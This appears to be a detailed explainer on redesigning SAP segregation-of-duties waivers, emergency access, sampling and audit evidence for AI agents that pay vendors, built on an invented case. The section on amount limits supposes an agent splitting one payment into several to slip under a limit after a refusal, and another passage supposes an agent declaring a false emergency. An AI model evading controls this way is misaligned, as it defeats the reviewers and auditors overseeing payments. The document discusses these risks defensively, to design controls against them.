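#### Whether anyone did the review

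The review takes place outside the software. According to a reply on SAP's forum, Access Control documents the control, while the monitor may run a separate report on the use of the risky functions.

In older releases, SAP generates an alert if the monitor has not run the required report within the specified period. According to SAP's *Alert Notification*, the company can also email the approver about a missed control, provided the monitor performs that control with an SAP transaction. Ben can avoid an alert by opening the report and closing it unread, and if his review consists of telephone calls, he can skip it without triggering one.

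In the cloud product, SAP also expects the monitor to test the control, decide whether it passed and document the result, and the compliance team can track each test. The same product has an optional risk score that adds up a user's roles, used roles and risks, then subtracts the mitigated risks. With equal weights, a user with two mitigated conflicts gets the same score as a user with the same roles and no conflicts, which is reasonable only if the reviews work.

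Control assignments can also remain in place after they are no longer needed. Mastering SAP's *Manage Invalid Mitigations in SAP Access Control 10.1* describes how to automatically remove controls that a user no longer needs and extend those that have expired. For an agent, a company should automate only the removal, because an expiry date is useful only if someone reconsiders the assignment when it expires.

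### Rewriting the waiver for an agent

The manager who accepted Ana's conflict assumed the speed and memory of a human clerk, and neither assumption holds for her agent. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rules for federal agencies, requires managers to review a process's controls promptly when the process changes significantly. Handing payments to an agent is such a change, so a sensible default is that no existing waiver covers an agent until someone approves it again.

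A waiver for a user and a risk then becomes a condition on transactions. The limits in the second column are invented.

| | Waiver for Ana | Waiver for her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Ana | The agent, only when it works for Ana |
| What | Maintaining vendors and paying them | Paying a vendor after changing its bank account |
| Vendors | All | Utilities with a contract on file |
| Amount | No limit | EUR 2,000 in total until someone confirms the account |
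| Expiry | 31 December | 30 June |
| Approver | The control's approver | Ben, by name, for anything outside these limits |
| Review | Monthly | The next working day, for every payment under the waiver |

The payment to V-204 exceeds the waiver's maximum amount, so it still goes to Ben. For a payment within the waiver's limits, the interceptor (the company's code that looks up the facts for the rule) leaves the bank change out of its count and logs the waiver's number. The company has to store the waivers where neither Ana nor the agent can edit them.

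The validity dates carry over unchanged, but they are more effective for the agent. When Ana's waiver ends, the conflict reappears in the access analysis, but she keeps her access until somebody removes it. The interceptor stops finding a match as soon as the agent's waiver ends, so the check holds the next payment.

### Sampling after the fact

A monthly review depends on the reviewer finding a bad payment among the good ones. Suppose Ben examines 25 payments chosen at random. If *N* is the number of payments, *b* the number of bad ones and *n* the size of his sample, the chance that he finds at least one is

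*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *b*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. With one bad payment, this simplifies to *n*/*N*.

| Payments | Bad payments | Sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 25 | 6% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 25 | 47% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 375 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1,035 | 95% |

The first row could be a month of Ana's work and the second a month of her agent's. Only 0.25% of the agent's payments are bad, compared with 2.5% of Ana's, but it makes 100 times as many payments and so ten times as many bad ones. Ben's chance of noticing a bad payment falls from about five in eight to one in sixteen.

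The third row separates the two causes. If the agent were as inaccurate as Ana, Ben would still have a 47% chance of finding a bad payment. Most of the drop comes from the agent's greater accuracy, which makes bad payments rarer in any sample. A company that watches only the error rate would see an improvement, and a clean sample would seem to confirm it.

At three minutes per payment, Ben needs an hour and a quarter to check 25 payments and about 52 hours to check 1,035. Even with the larger sample, he would find fewer than three of the ten bad payments on average, although finding the first should lead him to search for the others.

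The review also comes late, since Ben wouldn't examine a 10 March payment until early April. SAP states that users can review, override and reverse what its agents do, but reversing a payment in the ledger doesn't bring back money that has reached a thief's account.

Review can still be useful for employees. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, which summarises ACFE's 2026 findings, reports that the median fraud loss was 55% lower at organizations with management review and 53% lower at those with proactive data monitoring than at those without these controls. The organizations compared may also differ in other ways.

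### Reviewing every payment by rule

A company can instead apply a rule to all 4,000 payments and have Ben read only those the rule selects. Suppose the rule selects payments to accounts that the same duty-holder introduced and nobody has confirmed. If it selects 60, including all ten bad ones, Ben can read them all in three hours. If he read only a random 25 of the 60, there would still be a 99.8% chance that they included at least one bad payment.

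Companies already use did-do results this way for employees. Protiviti's *SoD Empowerment With SAP Access Violation Management By Pathlock* describes an energy company that spent heavily on periodic reports about transactions by people with conflicting access. It now sends the actual exceptions for more than 20 risks to local supervisors, which Protiviti says nearly eliminated the work. The supervisors still see a transaction only after it happens, but for an agent, the company can select exceptions the same way before the payment file goes to the bank.

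A rule catches only the kind of problem it was written to catch. If the ten bad payments were duplicate payments of genuine invoices, sent to unchanged accounts, the rule would select none of them.

*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) gives a broader example, without naming a company. Agents on four platforms close deals, post revenue, buy services and update sales commissions. Each agent's access passes review, but in 87 cases the company pays more in commission than it earns on the deal. Nobody notices for nine months, until a manual margin analysis happens to combine the right data. Neither a rule about bank accounts nor any standard segregation-of-duties rule would have caught this.

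Ben should therefore keep a small random sample alongside the rule to find kinds of error that nobody has written a rule for. Because the sample is small, he can check each payment more thoroughly. Acciarri and Sullivan, of the audit and consulting firm PwC, also recommend continuous monitoring with defined thresholds for acceptable variation, though they suggest no values. One such threshold could stop the agent if the share of payments selected by the rule doubles from one week to the next.

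### Amount limits and split payments

Many waivers exempt small amounts, on the assumption that a small payment can do little harm. With a limit of EUR 10,000 per payment, the company's exposure is up to EUR 400,000 for 40 payments and up to EUR 40 million for 4,000.

An agent can also stay within the limit by splitting a payment, for example by turning EUR 48,000 into five payments of EUR 9,600, all of which pass. A clerk who did this would probably know she was evading a control, but an agent may only be trying to finish its task after a refusal, particularly if the refusal message included the limit. The message should therefore include the need for Ben's approval but not the limit.

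A better limit applies to a running total:

amount proposed + all payments to the same account since the unconfirmed change ≤ limit

With a limit of EUR 10,000, the check allows the first payment of EUR 9,600 but holds the second, which would bring the total to EUR 19,200.

- The total should follow the bank account, because an agent could spread payments over several vendor records that share one.
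- It should include payments by every agent and person behind the bank change. Otherwise Ana could divide the amount among her agents.
- It should run from the bank change until someone confirms the account. A total that starts again each month would allow EUR 9,600 in March and again in April.
- The check has to reserve the amount before it allows a call. If five calls arrive at the same moment and each looks up past payments, each finds a total of zero.

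Real vendors sometimes receive instalments, so the company could also test the invoice's full amount. Any part payment of a EUR 48,000 invoice would then count as EUR 48,000.

The limit on each account doesn't cap the total loss. If an agent changed the details of 200 utilities, a limit of EUR 2,000 each would still allow a loss of EUR 400,000. The waiver also needs a total limit, such as EUR 20,000 a month across all vendors, after which every payment goes to Ben.

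### Small offices

SAP gives the example of a small office where one person has to take over two roles in a process, so the company can't remove the conflict. GAO accepts the same reason for federal agencies, and expects management to design alternative controls against fraud, waste and abuse when limited personnel make separation impractical. But in ACFE's fraud cases, organizations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, USD 126,000.

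Agents can weaken this excuse, but not by replacing the missing colleague. If Ana instructs both the agent that maintains vendors and the agent that pays them, she still holds both duties.

Runtime checks weaken the small-office case for waiving segregation of duties because they reduce the staff time that separation takes. An office manager who doesn't have time to maintain all vendor records or approve every payment may still have time to confirm a few bank changes. If three vendors change banks in a month and each call takes ten minutes, the manager spends half an hour on them. A company that renews its small-office waiver every year should ask whether that is still too much time.

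The excuse of having too few staff to separate duties applies again if one person owns every agent and can change their instructions without review. One person can also end up in this position at a large company, for example when an enthusiastic accounts payable employee builds all the agents. That company has enough staff to separate the duties, so it should assign a second owner.

In an office with only one person, that person can ask an outside accountant to confirm new accounts by telephone. If that is impractical, whoever would bear the loss should accept the risk in writing, with a low limit on payments to unconfirmed accounts.

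### Emergency access

Companies also suspend separation for short periods. In SAP's *Preparing Emergency Access Management*, one example is an accountant who must urgently correct financial documents from earlier periods. SAP calls this person a firefighter. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The firefighter requests access to a firefighter ID, a special account with broad powers.
2. The owner of that ID approves the request for certain dates.
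3. The firefighter opens a session and enters a reason code.
4. SAP logs the session and sends the log to a controller, who reviews it.

In a second version, the firefighter receives a temporary role and works under her own account. A company can configure only one version at a time, and the choice affects the did-do test. With a firefighter ID, SAP's change history records the ID, not the person, so a check that read only this history would attribute a bank change to a shared account. Only one firefighter can use an ID at a time, so the check can still identify the person by matching the time of the change to a session. With the temporary role, the history records the person's own account.

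The log that the controller reviews can be detailed. In an example from SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session*, it contains the old and new values of a vendor's house number and telephone number. The controller can ask the firefighter for an explanation before approving the log, and a separate report lists segregation-of-duties conflicts that arose during emergency sessions. However, SAP can collect only what the target system records, and detailed logs are not available for web browser sessions.

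NTT DATA's *What is the SAP GRC Firefighter Controller?* suggests checking, among other things, that there is an incident number and that the actions match the intended ones. This can be hard even when the firefighter is human. SAP has a support article titled *Firefighter Log Summary Report too much technical for FF Controllers*.

#### One task instead of one session

Emergency access for an agent should still require a reason, an approval, an expiry and a separate reviewer. It should not grant broad powers and rely on a later review, because an agent can do more in an hour than a controller can read in a week, and a broad session opened to correct one document would also let the agent change every vendor's bank account.

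The company can replace the session with a grant for one task. In the invented example, Ben might allow the agent to pay V-204 EUR 48,000 for one invoice, to one account number, before 18:00 on 10 March. The grant ends when the agent uses it and, as with approvals in L3M, any change to these values cancels it. The review is short because the controller only has to compare one payment with one grant.

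The scoped tokens that SAP (2026) describes limit only which functions an agent can use, such as paying vendors, so the company would have to check the vendor, amount and number of uses itself.

Task grants also suit work that is rare but not urgent. Rambo recommends taking month-end permissions away from regular users and assigning them to firefighter IDs. An agent that reopens an accounting period once a month could likewise receive a grant for one company code and one period, and have no permission to reopen periods for the rest of the month.

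An agent should not be able to declare an emergency. A forged letter asking to change a supplier's bank account will often demand immediate payment too, and the agent could repeat that demand as its reason for the emergency. A person should open the emergency request after checking that the need is urgent. Most payments are not urgent. If V-204's payment waits two days for Ben, the company may owe a late fee, which is small compared with EUR 48,000 in the wrong account.

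| Instrument | Carries over unchanged | Must be rewritten | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating control | Risk, approver, validity dates | The user becomes an agent working for a named person; the risk becomes limits on vendors and amounts | A small monthly sample as the main protection |
| Alert for a missed review | Notice to the approver | A missed review suspends the waiver | Proof that someone started the report |
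| Small-office acceptance | A named person accepts the loss | Separation applies only to payments with an open conflict | A second agent as the second person |
| Emergency access | Reason, approval, expiry, separate reviewer | The session becomes a grant for one task | Broad powers with a later review |

### Who may grant an exception

SAP's division of responsibility, in which the risk owner accepts the conflict and a different person monitors it, still works for long-term waivers. A single held payment needs a reviewer who can also find out whether the bank account is genuine. Ben qualifies because he can call V-204 and had no part in the bank change.

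SAP's software stops a user from being both firefighter and controller for the same firefighter ID, and from monitoring a mitigating control that covers them. Like dual control, both checks compare user accounts, so the software could accept Ana's agent as the firefighter and Ana as the controller who reviews it. The company has to compare duty-holders instead. SAP also lets administrators assign firefighter IDs without approval, an option that a company should switch off or forbid for agents.

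*Access Control and Segregation of Duties*, an unofficial framework for governing agents on Microsoft's platforms, describes a workable procedure. When someone submits an agent for approval, the workflow removes that person from the list of eligible approvers. If nobody remains, it escalates the request and logs an exception. The highest-risk agents need two approvers. For a payment, the workflow should remove from the list everyone who holds a duty in either the bank change or the payment.

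#### Ana and her own agent's exception

Suppose the check holds the payment to V-204 while Ben is on vacation, and Ana asks to approve the exception herself. She has a good argument. The company has already accepted that she may both maintain vendors and pay them, and her agent can't do anything she can't do. Her approval would therefore permit only what she could do by hand that afternoon, and waiting for Ben would only add delay.

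Ana is right about her powers, but the company accepted her conflict on the condition that someone else would review the result. Her approval would replace that review with her own word. It would also fail to catch a forgery in the most likely case, that she is honest. If she forwarded a forged letter to the agent on 3 March because she believed it, she would approve the payment on 10 March for the same reason. A colleague who telephones the vendor could discover the forgery. Volume matters too, because Ana could approve fifty such exceptions in the time it takes her to make two payments by hand.

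GAO says segregation of duties should prevent one person from overriding automated processes, and Ana's approval would be such an override. More than half of the frauds in ACFE's cases occurred because controls were missing or someone overrode them.

The strongest part of her argument is the comparison with manual work. SAP promises that users can always complete a task without AI, so if Ana can open the payment program and pay V-204 herself, holding her agent's payment won't stop her if she is dishonest. This is a reason to hold the manual payment too, by using SAP's dual control of bank details and letting only people like Ben confirm them. It doesn't justify letting her release the agent's payment. If the company chooses not to restrict manual payments, the hold still protects it against honest mistakes, but the risk owner should record that it doesn't protect against dishonesty by Ana.

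Ana can still confirm that the company received the services, that the invoice is correct and that EUR 48,000 is the right amount. The company should record her approval of these points separately from the exception, so that nobody later mistakes it for a second person's confirmation of the bank account.

The company should treat Ben's vacation as a staffing problem and name a deputy before he leaves. The deputy must not be someone who takes instructions from Ana, because she could then tell the deputy to approve, and nobody would have independently checked her decision even though the log would show another name.

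## What auditors test and what they have said about agents

Ben's call to V-204 protects the EUR 48,000 even if he doesn't record it. But the company's external auditor doesn't hear the call, so the auditor needs evidence that Ben makes such calls and that the runtime check sends him the right payments.

### The audit of internal control

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. Section 404(a) requires management to assess these controls every year, and section 404(b) requires an external auditor to give an opinion on them. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the auditor requirement applies to larger filers, with an exception for some "emerging growth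 companies".

Fewer companies may need the audit in future. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to require it only of companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least USD 2 billion (Venable, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, writes that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would be exempt by default. An advisory council of the Center for Audit Quality also called the threshold too broad, according to the Center's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026). In mid-October the SEC was still finalizing the rules on its 2026 agenda, according to *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?* (Ouseph, 2026). A separate part of the law requires management's own assessment, so a company exempt from the audit would still have a use for most of the tests below.

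The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and the PCAOB's *AS 2201* is its standard for this audit. It distinguishes three grades of problem:

- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time in the normal course of their work.
- A significant deficiency is serious enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.
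- A material weakness leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

The auditor must give an adverse opinion on the controls if they have even one material weakness. The opinion covers the controls as of one date, normally the end of the financial year.

A diverted payment causes a misstatement because the ledger shows V-204's invoice as paid while the company still owes the money. Liabilities are EUR 48,000 too low, and the loss is unrecorded. In a large company, this amount is far below what an auditor considers material, so the company can lose the money and still receive a clean opinion. The auditor is concerned with how large such errors could become before someone notices.

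### How an auditor would test the vendor rule

Suppose Clara audits Ana's company, which is listed in the US, closes its accounts on 31 December, and has run the vendor rule since 1 February. Clara first decides whether to test the rule, because PCAOB rules let her skip redundant controls. She may test SAP's dual control instead of the runtime check if the dual control blocks payments after every bank change and only people who never instruct agents can confirm the change. She needs to test the runtime check if Ana can confirm changes that her own agent made.

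An auditor examines many of Ben's decisions because his care may vary from day to day. The Cedar rule always gives the same answer for the same facts. Under AS 2201, an automated control "would generally be expected to be lower risk" if the relevant IT general controls work. The standard doesn't set a number of test transactions, so Clara can choose one for each path through the rule's logic.

The Cedar rule has four paths for a payment call: the agent is only proposing the payment, or the number of open bank changes is zero, above zero or missing. Covering these paths for both payment tools takes eight tests. The interceptor, the code that supplies the number, has more branches and adds seven tests. Four cover an unconfirmed account that came from the agent, from Ana typing into SAP, from an unrelated colleague or from an unidentifiable source. One covers a confirmed account, and two cover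 payments inside and outside a waiver.

An auditor may therefore learn more about the logic from fifteen tests than from a random sample of the 44,000 payments the agent makes between February and December, because the sample might not include any payment with a missing count.

#### Evidence for the rest of the year

The tests show how the software behaved on one day. To extend the result to the rest of the year, Clara relies on IT general controls, which cover who can change programs, who has access to them and how the company runs its systems. For the vendor rule, these controls must cover the policy engine, the rules and the data that the interceptor reads.

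| What Clara has to establish | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The check recognises every tool that can pay | The mapping, compared with the tools agents can reach | A payment tool missing from the mapping |
| Only approved changes reached the rule | Version history of the rules, interceptor and mapping, with an approval for each change | One person who can write, approve and release a change |
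| The rule gives the right answers | Payments it allowed and payments it refused | A test system running a different version |
| The rule was active | The history of its settings and the gateway's | A week in log-only mode |
| The log is complete | SAP's payments, matched to the gateway's decisions | Payments without a decision |
| The facts are reliable | The list of people and agents who can edit confirmations and waivers | Ana or her agent on that list |

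A screenshot of the settings on the day of the audit would not be enough for the fourth row, because it would not show whether the checks had run in log-only mode for a week in June.

Clara tests the log by comparing it with SAP's records, as the company does when it looks for unmapped routes. If SAP shows 44,000 agent payments and the gateway log contains only 43,988 of them, she asks about each of the 12 missing payments, because they may all have used the same unguarded route.

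She would also treat a wrong decision by the rule differently from a clerk's slip. Under PCAOB guidance, a control can be effective without being perfect. But if the rule wrongly allowed one payment, it will probably allow every payment with the same features. Clara has to find the cause and then the other payments it affected.

Eleven months are enough for the auditor to judge the rule for her opinion as of 31 December. If she also wants to rely on the rule in her audit of the accounts, and so examine fewer payments herself, she needs evidence for the whole period of reliance, and the eleven months don't cover January.

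#### Ben's part of the control

The software only holds the payment. Ben decides whether to release it, and Clara has to test that step as she would any other manual control. The standard ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking questions, observing, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Ben's assurance that he always phones the vendor is not enough by itself.

Clara could select 25 confirmations and check that Ben recorded the date, the person he spoke to and the number he called. She could then compare that number with the one in the vendor's file before the bank change. If Ben took the number from the letter that requested the change, the control failed, even if the vendor was genuine.

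#### A gateway run by a vendor

If another company runs the gateway, its controls become part of the evidence. Clara can use a SOC 1 report, in which the provider's own auditor describes those controls. Under AS 2201, a report that describes only their design is not evidence that they worked, so that auditor must also have tested them.

If the report covers the year to 30 September and Clara's opinion is for 31 December, she has to ask what changed at the provider in the three months between and may need further tests. She also has to check that the company performs the controls the report leaves to customers. The company still has to show that it wrote the right rule, even if the provider shows that its engine evaluates rules correctly.

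KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents inside ERP products. It advises companies to check whether a report has control objectives specific to agents or only general ones for the ERP system. It also says that vendors' AI certifications generally do not address the process risks that matter for ICFR. Clara would therefore learn little about payments to V-204 from a certificate for good AI governance.

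#### The second year

Clara may be able to repeat less of this work next year. For fully automated controls, AS 2201 permits benchmarking, in which the auditor relies on an earlier test after verifying that the control has not changed. The auditor must still test the general controls and find them effective.

The Cedar rule suits this approach because it is short and has a version history. The interceptor suits it less well, especially if the company keeps adding tools and waivers. The standard also warns that an automated control may depend on related tables and data, such as the rate table used in an interest calculation. The mapping and the list of confirmed accounts are such tables. An unchanged program would give a different answer if someone moved a payment tool to the wrong function in the mapping.

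Keeping the check outside the model helps when the model changes. Uniqus Consultech argues in *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) that when a model is integral to a key control, changing the model creates a distinct control, which must operate for a sufficient period before anyone can rely on it. If the supplier replaces the model behind Ana's agent in November, the vendor rule remains the same control, because the model has no part in its decision. If a model had been deciding which payments to hold, Clara might have only weeks of evidence for the new control by year-end.

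### Ana's access conflict once the check is running

The access analysis still shows that Ana can maintain vendors and pay them. Management tells Clara that this no longer matters because the runtime check blocks the combination.

Clara cannot drop the matter just because Ana has never misused her access. Under AS 2201, a control deficiency's severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility of a misstatement and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. Clara can consider the runtime check as a compensating control, which makes up for a weakness elsewhere. To count, it must "operate at a level of precision that would prevent or detect" a material misstatement.

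The check applies only to payments that go through the gateway, so it compensates for the conflict only if Ana has no other way to pay.

| Situation | Can the runtime check lower the severity? |
|---|---|
| Only the agent has both duties, and it cannot pay outside the gateway | Yes |
| Ana has both duties, and SAP's dual control makes someone independent confirm bank changes before manual payments | Yes, together with dual control |
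| Ana has both duties and can pay by hand without a second person | No, not for her manual payments |
| Ana can edit the rule or the confirmations | No |

A runtime check is most useful to an auditor in the case in the first row. An agent that works on its own has a conflict that no employee has. If the company gives the agent's account no other way to make payments, the check covers every payment the agent can make. Clara can then conclude that the agent has broad access but cannot use the dangerous combination without review.

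#### How much could go wrong

For the third row, management might argue that the remaining risk is small. Suppose the agent pays EUR 12 million a month, while Ana pays only 40 vendors a month by hand, at an average of EUR 3,000 each. Her manual payments would total EUR 1.44 million a year, which is below Clara's materiality threshold if she sets it at EUR 5 million.

But the deficiency depends on what Ana could do, and this counts only what she does. Her access lets her pay any vendor, including all those the agent normally pays, which together receive EUR 144 million a year. PCAOB rules make the total of transactions exposed to a deficiency a factor in judging its size. Nobody expects Ana to steal EUR 144 million, and vendors would complain long before that, but she could take more than EUR 1.44 million.

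The answer would change if the company's bank refused manual payments by Ana totalling more than EUR 15,000 a day. She could then divert at most EUR 3.75 million in 250 working days, which is below EUR 5 million. Clara would still have to add any other weaknesses that affect the same accounts.

A monthly review can also help if Ben examines all the bank changes. He might find a diverted payment three weeks late, after the money has gone. That may be soon enough to satisfy Clara, because the company can still record the loss in its accounts before it publishes its figures, but too late for the treasurer.

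Removing Ana's right to pay by hand would be simpler, but SAP limits an agent acting for her to rights she also has, so the agent would lose the payment right too. The company could instead let the agent pay on its own authority and record who instructed it, or keep Ana's right and rely on dual control for manual payments.

PCAOB guidance, like GAO's, lets a small company with few accounting staff use other controls in place of segregation of duties, and the auditor evaluates those controls. A runtime check could be one of them, though it would have the same limit on what it covers.

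### The precedent of software robots

Companies faced a simpler version of this problem with robotic process automation (RPA), software that uses application screens as a clerk would. A bot might copy bank details from a form into a vendor record and later enter that vendor's invoices.

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five accounting and audit associations sponsor, publishes the framework that companies most commonly use to evaluate ICFR. It issued guidance on RPA before turning to AI. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes the earlier guidance as applying COSO's existing framework to rule-based robots that execute predefined tasks.

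Robots fit ordinary audit methods fairly well. A company can check the robot's account against its rule library, as it would an employee's. The robot also has a script, so an auditor can ask who wrote it, who approved it and whether it has changed since last year. Sandhu's condition that no single programmer can modify all the programs applies to these scripts too.

Like a robot, an agent has an account, but no script fixes what it will do next. An auditor who finds that an agent's instructions haven't changed since last year learns much less than they would with a robot, because the model or the documents the agent reads may have changed.

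The runtime check is more like a rule-based robot than an AI agent. COSO's 2026 guidance excludes rule-based automation from its definition of AI, so the established approach to automated controls applies to the check, even though the agent it controls falls under the new guidance.

Some companies are trying to make the agent's work more like a robot's. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* reports that early adopters use AI to write code that performs the task the same way each time, because they can test the code. For example, an agent could write a program that matches invoices to orders, and a person could review it before the company runs it. The program would handle unusual invoices less flexibly than an agent. KPMG also reports that finance leaders disagree about whether AI will replace RPA, and that some still consider robots cheaper and more predictable for structured work.

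### What COSO and the accounting firms recommend

COSO explicitly leaves out segregation of duties in ERP systems, which it treats as established guidance that is still necessary. It does not explain how to turn an access risk into a test on an agent's payment. Its advice on separation mainly concerns the people who run the AI. It asks companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output.

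In one example, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. A person reviews the rest. Lowering the threshold lets more entries bypass review, so COSO requires that several parties approve any change to it, that evidence is logged, and that entries posted afterwards are sampled.

The same reasoning applies to the EUR 2,000 limit in the waiver for Ana's agent. If an administrator raised it to EUR 50,000, the V-204 payment would pass, and every log entry would correctly record the payment as compliant. A company should therefore require a second approver for limits and waivers as well as for code, and Ana should not be either approver.

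COSO also warns that agents that route work can create conflicts. A routing rule might send a payment to an approver who helped prepare it. COSO recommends simulating routing changes before they go live and counting the conflicts that occur.

COSO's definition of reliance helps determine how much evidence Ben's approval needs. Management relies on AI when an AI system's output forms part of the evidence that a control works. If Ben approves a bank change after reading only the agent's summary, the company is relying on the agent and needs records of the prompt, configuration and model version, a justified sample, and evidence that someone resolved the exceptions. If Ben telephones the vendor and records the answer, the summary is only a convenience and COSO expects less.

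Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) describes the guidance as an extension of COSO's existing framework, not a rulebook. It advises companies to set the amount of human review and segregation of duties according to the risk of each use, and to agree early with auditors on what counts as sufficient evidence. For the vendor rule, a company should have this conversation before the trial begins, because it cannot recreate logs it never kept.

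KPMG warns that a workflow of several agents can merge separate roles into one process, and that the risk grows when the agents share a model, because one flaw can affect them all. It recommends treating agents as privileged users, giving them as little access as possible, making their actions traceable and ensuring that people can stop them. It also notes that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail.

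Uniqus Consultech goes further, arguing that roles alone cannot enforce segregation of duties and that a user access review does not by itself show what an agent can do through its tools. It therefore recommends separating agents by what they do. An agent that processes invoices should have no write access to vendor records, and a payment should need authorization that the agent proposing it cannot supply or alter. After a vendor's bank details change, the company should keep the vendor out of the next payment run until someone independent has verified the new account.

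Under that design, Ana's agent would never hold both duties. This is safer where a company can provide two agents and two owners, and it gives an auditor a simple access list to inspect. The company would still need the hold, because a payment agent with no access to vendor records would pay a genuine invoice to a forged account.

Only some uses of AI in a finance department raise these questions. In *AI in Financial Reporting*, the accounting firm BDO considers AI part of the control environment when a company uses it for work such as ledger postings or reconciliations. Uniqus Consultech's definition also covers any agent that changes relevant master data. Under that definition, the agent's bank change on 3 March would bring it within scope even if it had never made a payment.

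### What regulators have said

AS 2201 dates from 2007 and has no rules for AI agents. According to the California Society of CPAs, amendments that now apply to audits of calendar year 2026 require auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information to include the relevant IT general controls. This requirement would cover a gateway log. But the PCAOB said the amendments concern technology-assisted analysis in general, not AI specifically.

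CalCPA's account of the PCAOB's position deals mostly with auditors' own use of AI. Inspectors have criticised firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries but did not document how they calibrated the tool or evaluated false alarms. Clara would face the same criticism if she used a model to search the gateway log and kept only its list of suspicious payments. The PCAOB is setting up a formal process for firms to consult it on new AI questions, so an audit firm may soon be able to ask about a case like Ana's.

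None of this settles whether dividing duties between agents satisfies segregation of duties. Neither the COSO guidance nor the KPMG and Deloitte papers cite a ruling on it from the PCAOB, the SEC or the UK's Financial Reporting Council. Those regulators may still have addressed the question, so a company that depends on the answer should ask its auditor. For now, the general tests in AS 2201 are the safest basis for a design.

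The CAQ suggests that audit committees ask management where automation, AI or redesigned workflows may be weakening segregation of duties. KPMG reports that external auditors now ask whether AI is involved in financial reporting, in some cases every quarter. Some finance executives find it hard to certify that it isn't, because they do not know every tool their staff use.

### How far companies have got

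Sources disagree about how widely companies use AI in financial reporting. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association that sells a guide to the subject, describes AI as already embedded in processing journal entries and closing the accounts in *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026) likewise states that AI in financial reporting has moved past the pilot phase. KPMG, however, reports that companies still largely keep AI out of journal entries and financial statement preparation because of concerns about governance and auditability. Part of the difference may be that some observers count an agent that drafts an entry for a person to post as adoption, while others do not.

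Surveys do little to resolve this. In a KPMG poll, 25% of respondents had a strong mandate from the top to adopt AI and a clear return on it, 65% had the mandate but no clear return yet, 10% left adoption to individual teams, and none chose to wait. KPMG gives no sample size, and since every figure is a multiple of 5%, the poll could have had as few as 20 respondents.

Holland (2026), in *GRC and Risk Intelligence for SAP*, reports a sponsored survey of SAP users from March to June 2026. The share who named integrated governance of identities, access and segregation of duties as one of their most important requirements rose from 14% in 2025 to 40%. The survey gives no sample size, but the 2025 percentages for that question are consistent with 21 people choosing two answers each, so the 14% would be three people. The share may have risen, but the size of the increase is unreliable.

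The same survey found that 43% of respondents used role-based access control, a category in which the survey includes SAP's Access Control, and 22% still tracked risk by hand or in spreadsheets. Companies that track risk by hand or in spreadsheets would have to build a reliable rule library before they could turn any of its rules into runtime checks. Neither survey measured how many companies could produce the evidence that Clara needs.

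### Whether an agent can be the independent reviewer

Ben's calls take time, so a company may ask whether a second agent could approve the payments that the runtime check holds. Published guidance contains support for both answers.

FEI's framework, written by a committee of controllers and chief accounting officers at large companies, lists four kinds of control that a company may use alone or in combination. One is "multi-model validation", in which the company compares one model's output with another's. The framework concentrates on outcomes a company can test, because it may be impossible to inspect how a model reached its answer. COSO lists the same method, and it accepts either a human or an automated step for the independent validation of changes to AI systems. KPMG expects companies to validate AI output through evolving methods that include this one (*COSO releases GenAI roadmap*,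 2026).

A good argument for this position is that auditors have never been able to inspect Ben's reasoning either, so they judge him by his results. A company could judge an agent the same way and more thoroughly. If Clara wants 95% confidence that a reviewer wrongly approves fewer than 2% of forged bank changes, she needs to test the reviewer on 149 forged cases and see no wrong approvals, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. An agent can process 149 cases in an afternoon. Ben would become suspicious long before the last one, and his results would be a poor guide to how he works in a normal week.

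Other passages point the other way. AS 2201 describes effective controls as performed by "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence", which fits Ben better than a model. Auditors also accept software controls, but they do so because the software applies fixed logic, and an agent reviewer has neither fixed logic nor a person's accountability. Uniqus Consultech says that agents cannot be accountable and that their owners must answer for the results. It also warns about self-review, where an agent prepares a reconciliation and then drafts the review of it, so the work and the evidence for it come from the same source. KPMG finds that most finance leaders consider AI manageable when it supports a person's decision, but see AI that executes a control by itself as a challenge for today's audits.

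The two sides are partly discussing different jobs. Comparing two models' answers can show that an amount or an account number is probably right. Segregation of duties also requires someone who has the authority to refuse the transaction, took no part in it, and will have to explain the decision later. A second model can supply evidence for that person's decision. That evidence is weaker than it looks if both models tend to make the same mistakes, as research on correlated errors suggests they do.

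For V-204, a reviewing agent still needs a reliable confirmation from the vendor, however well it performs on test cases. Once the company has that confirmation, an ordinary program could compare the account numbers, and Clara would find that program much easier to test than the agent.

A company can still use a second agent safely if the agent can only add holds. It might hold a payment because the wording of a letter resembles an earlier fraud, and Ben would then review the payment. If the hold is a mistake, Ben loses a few minutes. Clara does not need to rely on the agent, because it cannot release a payment that the vendor rule would hold.
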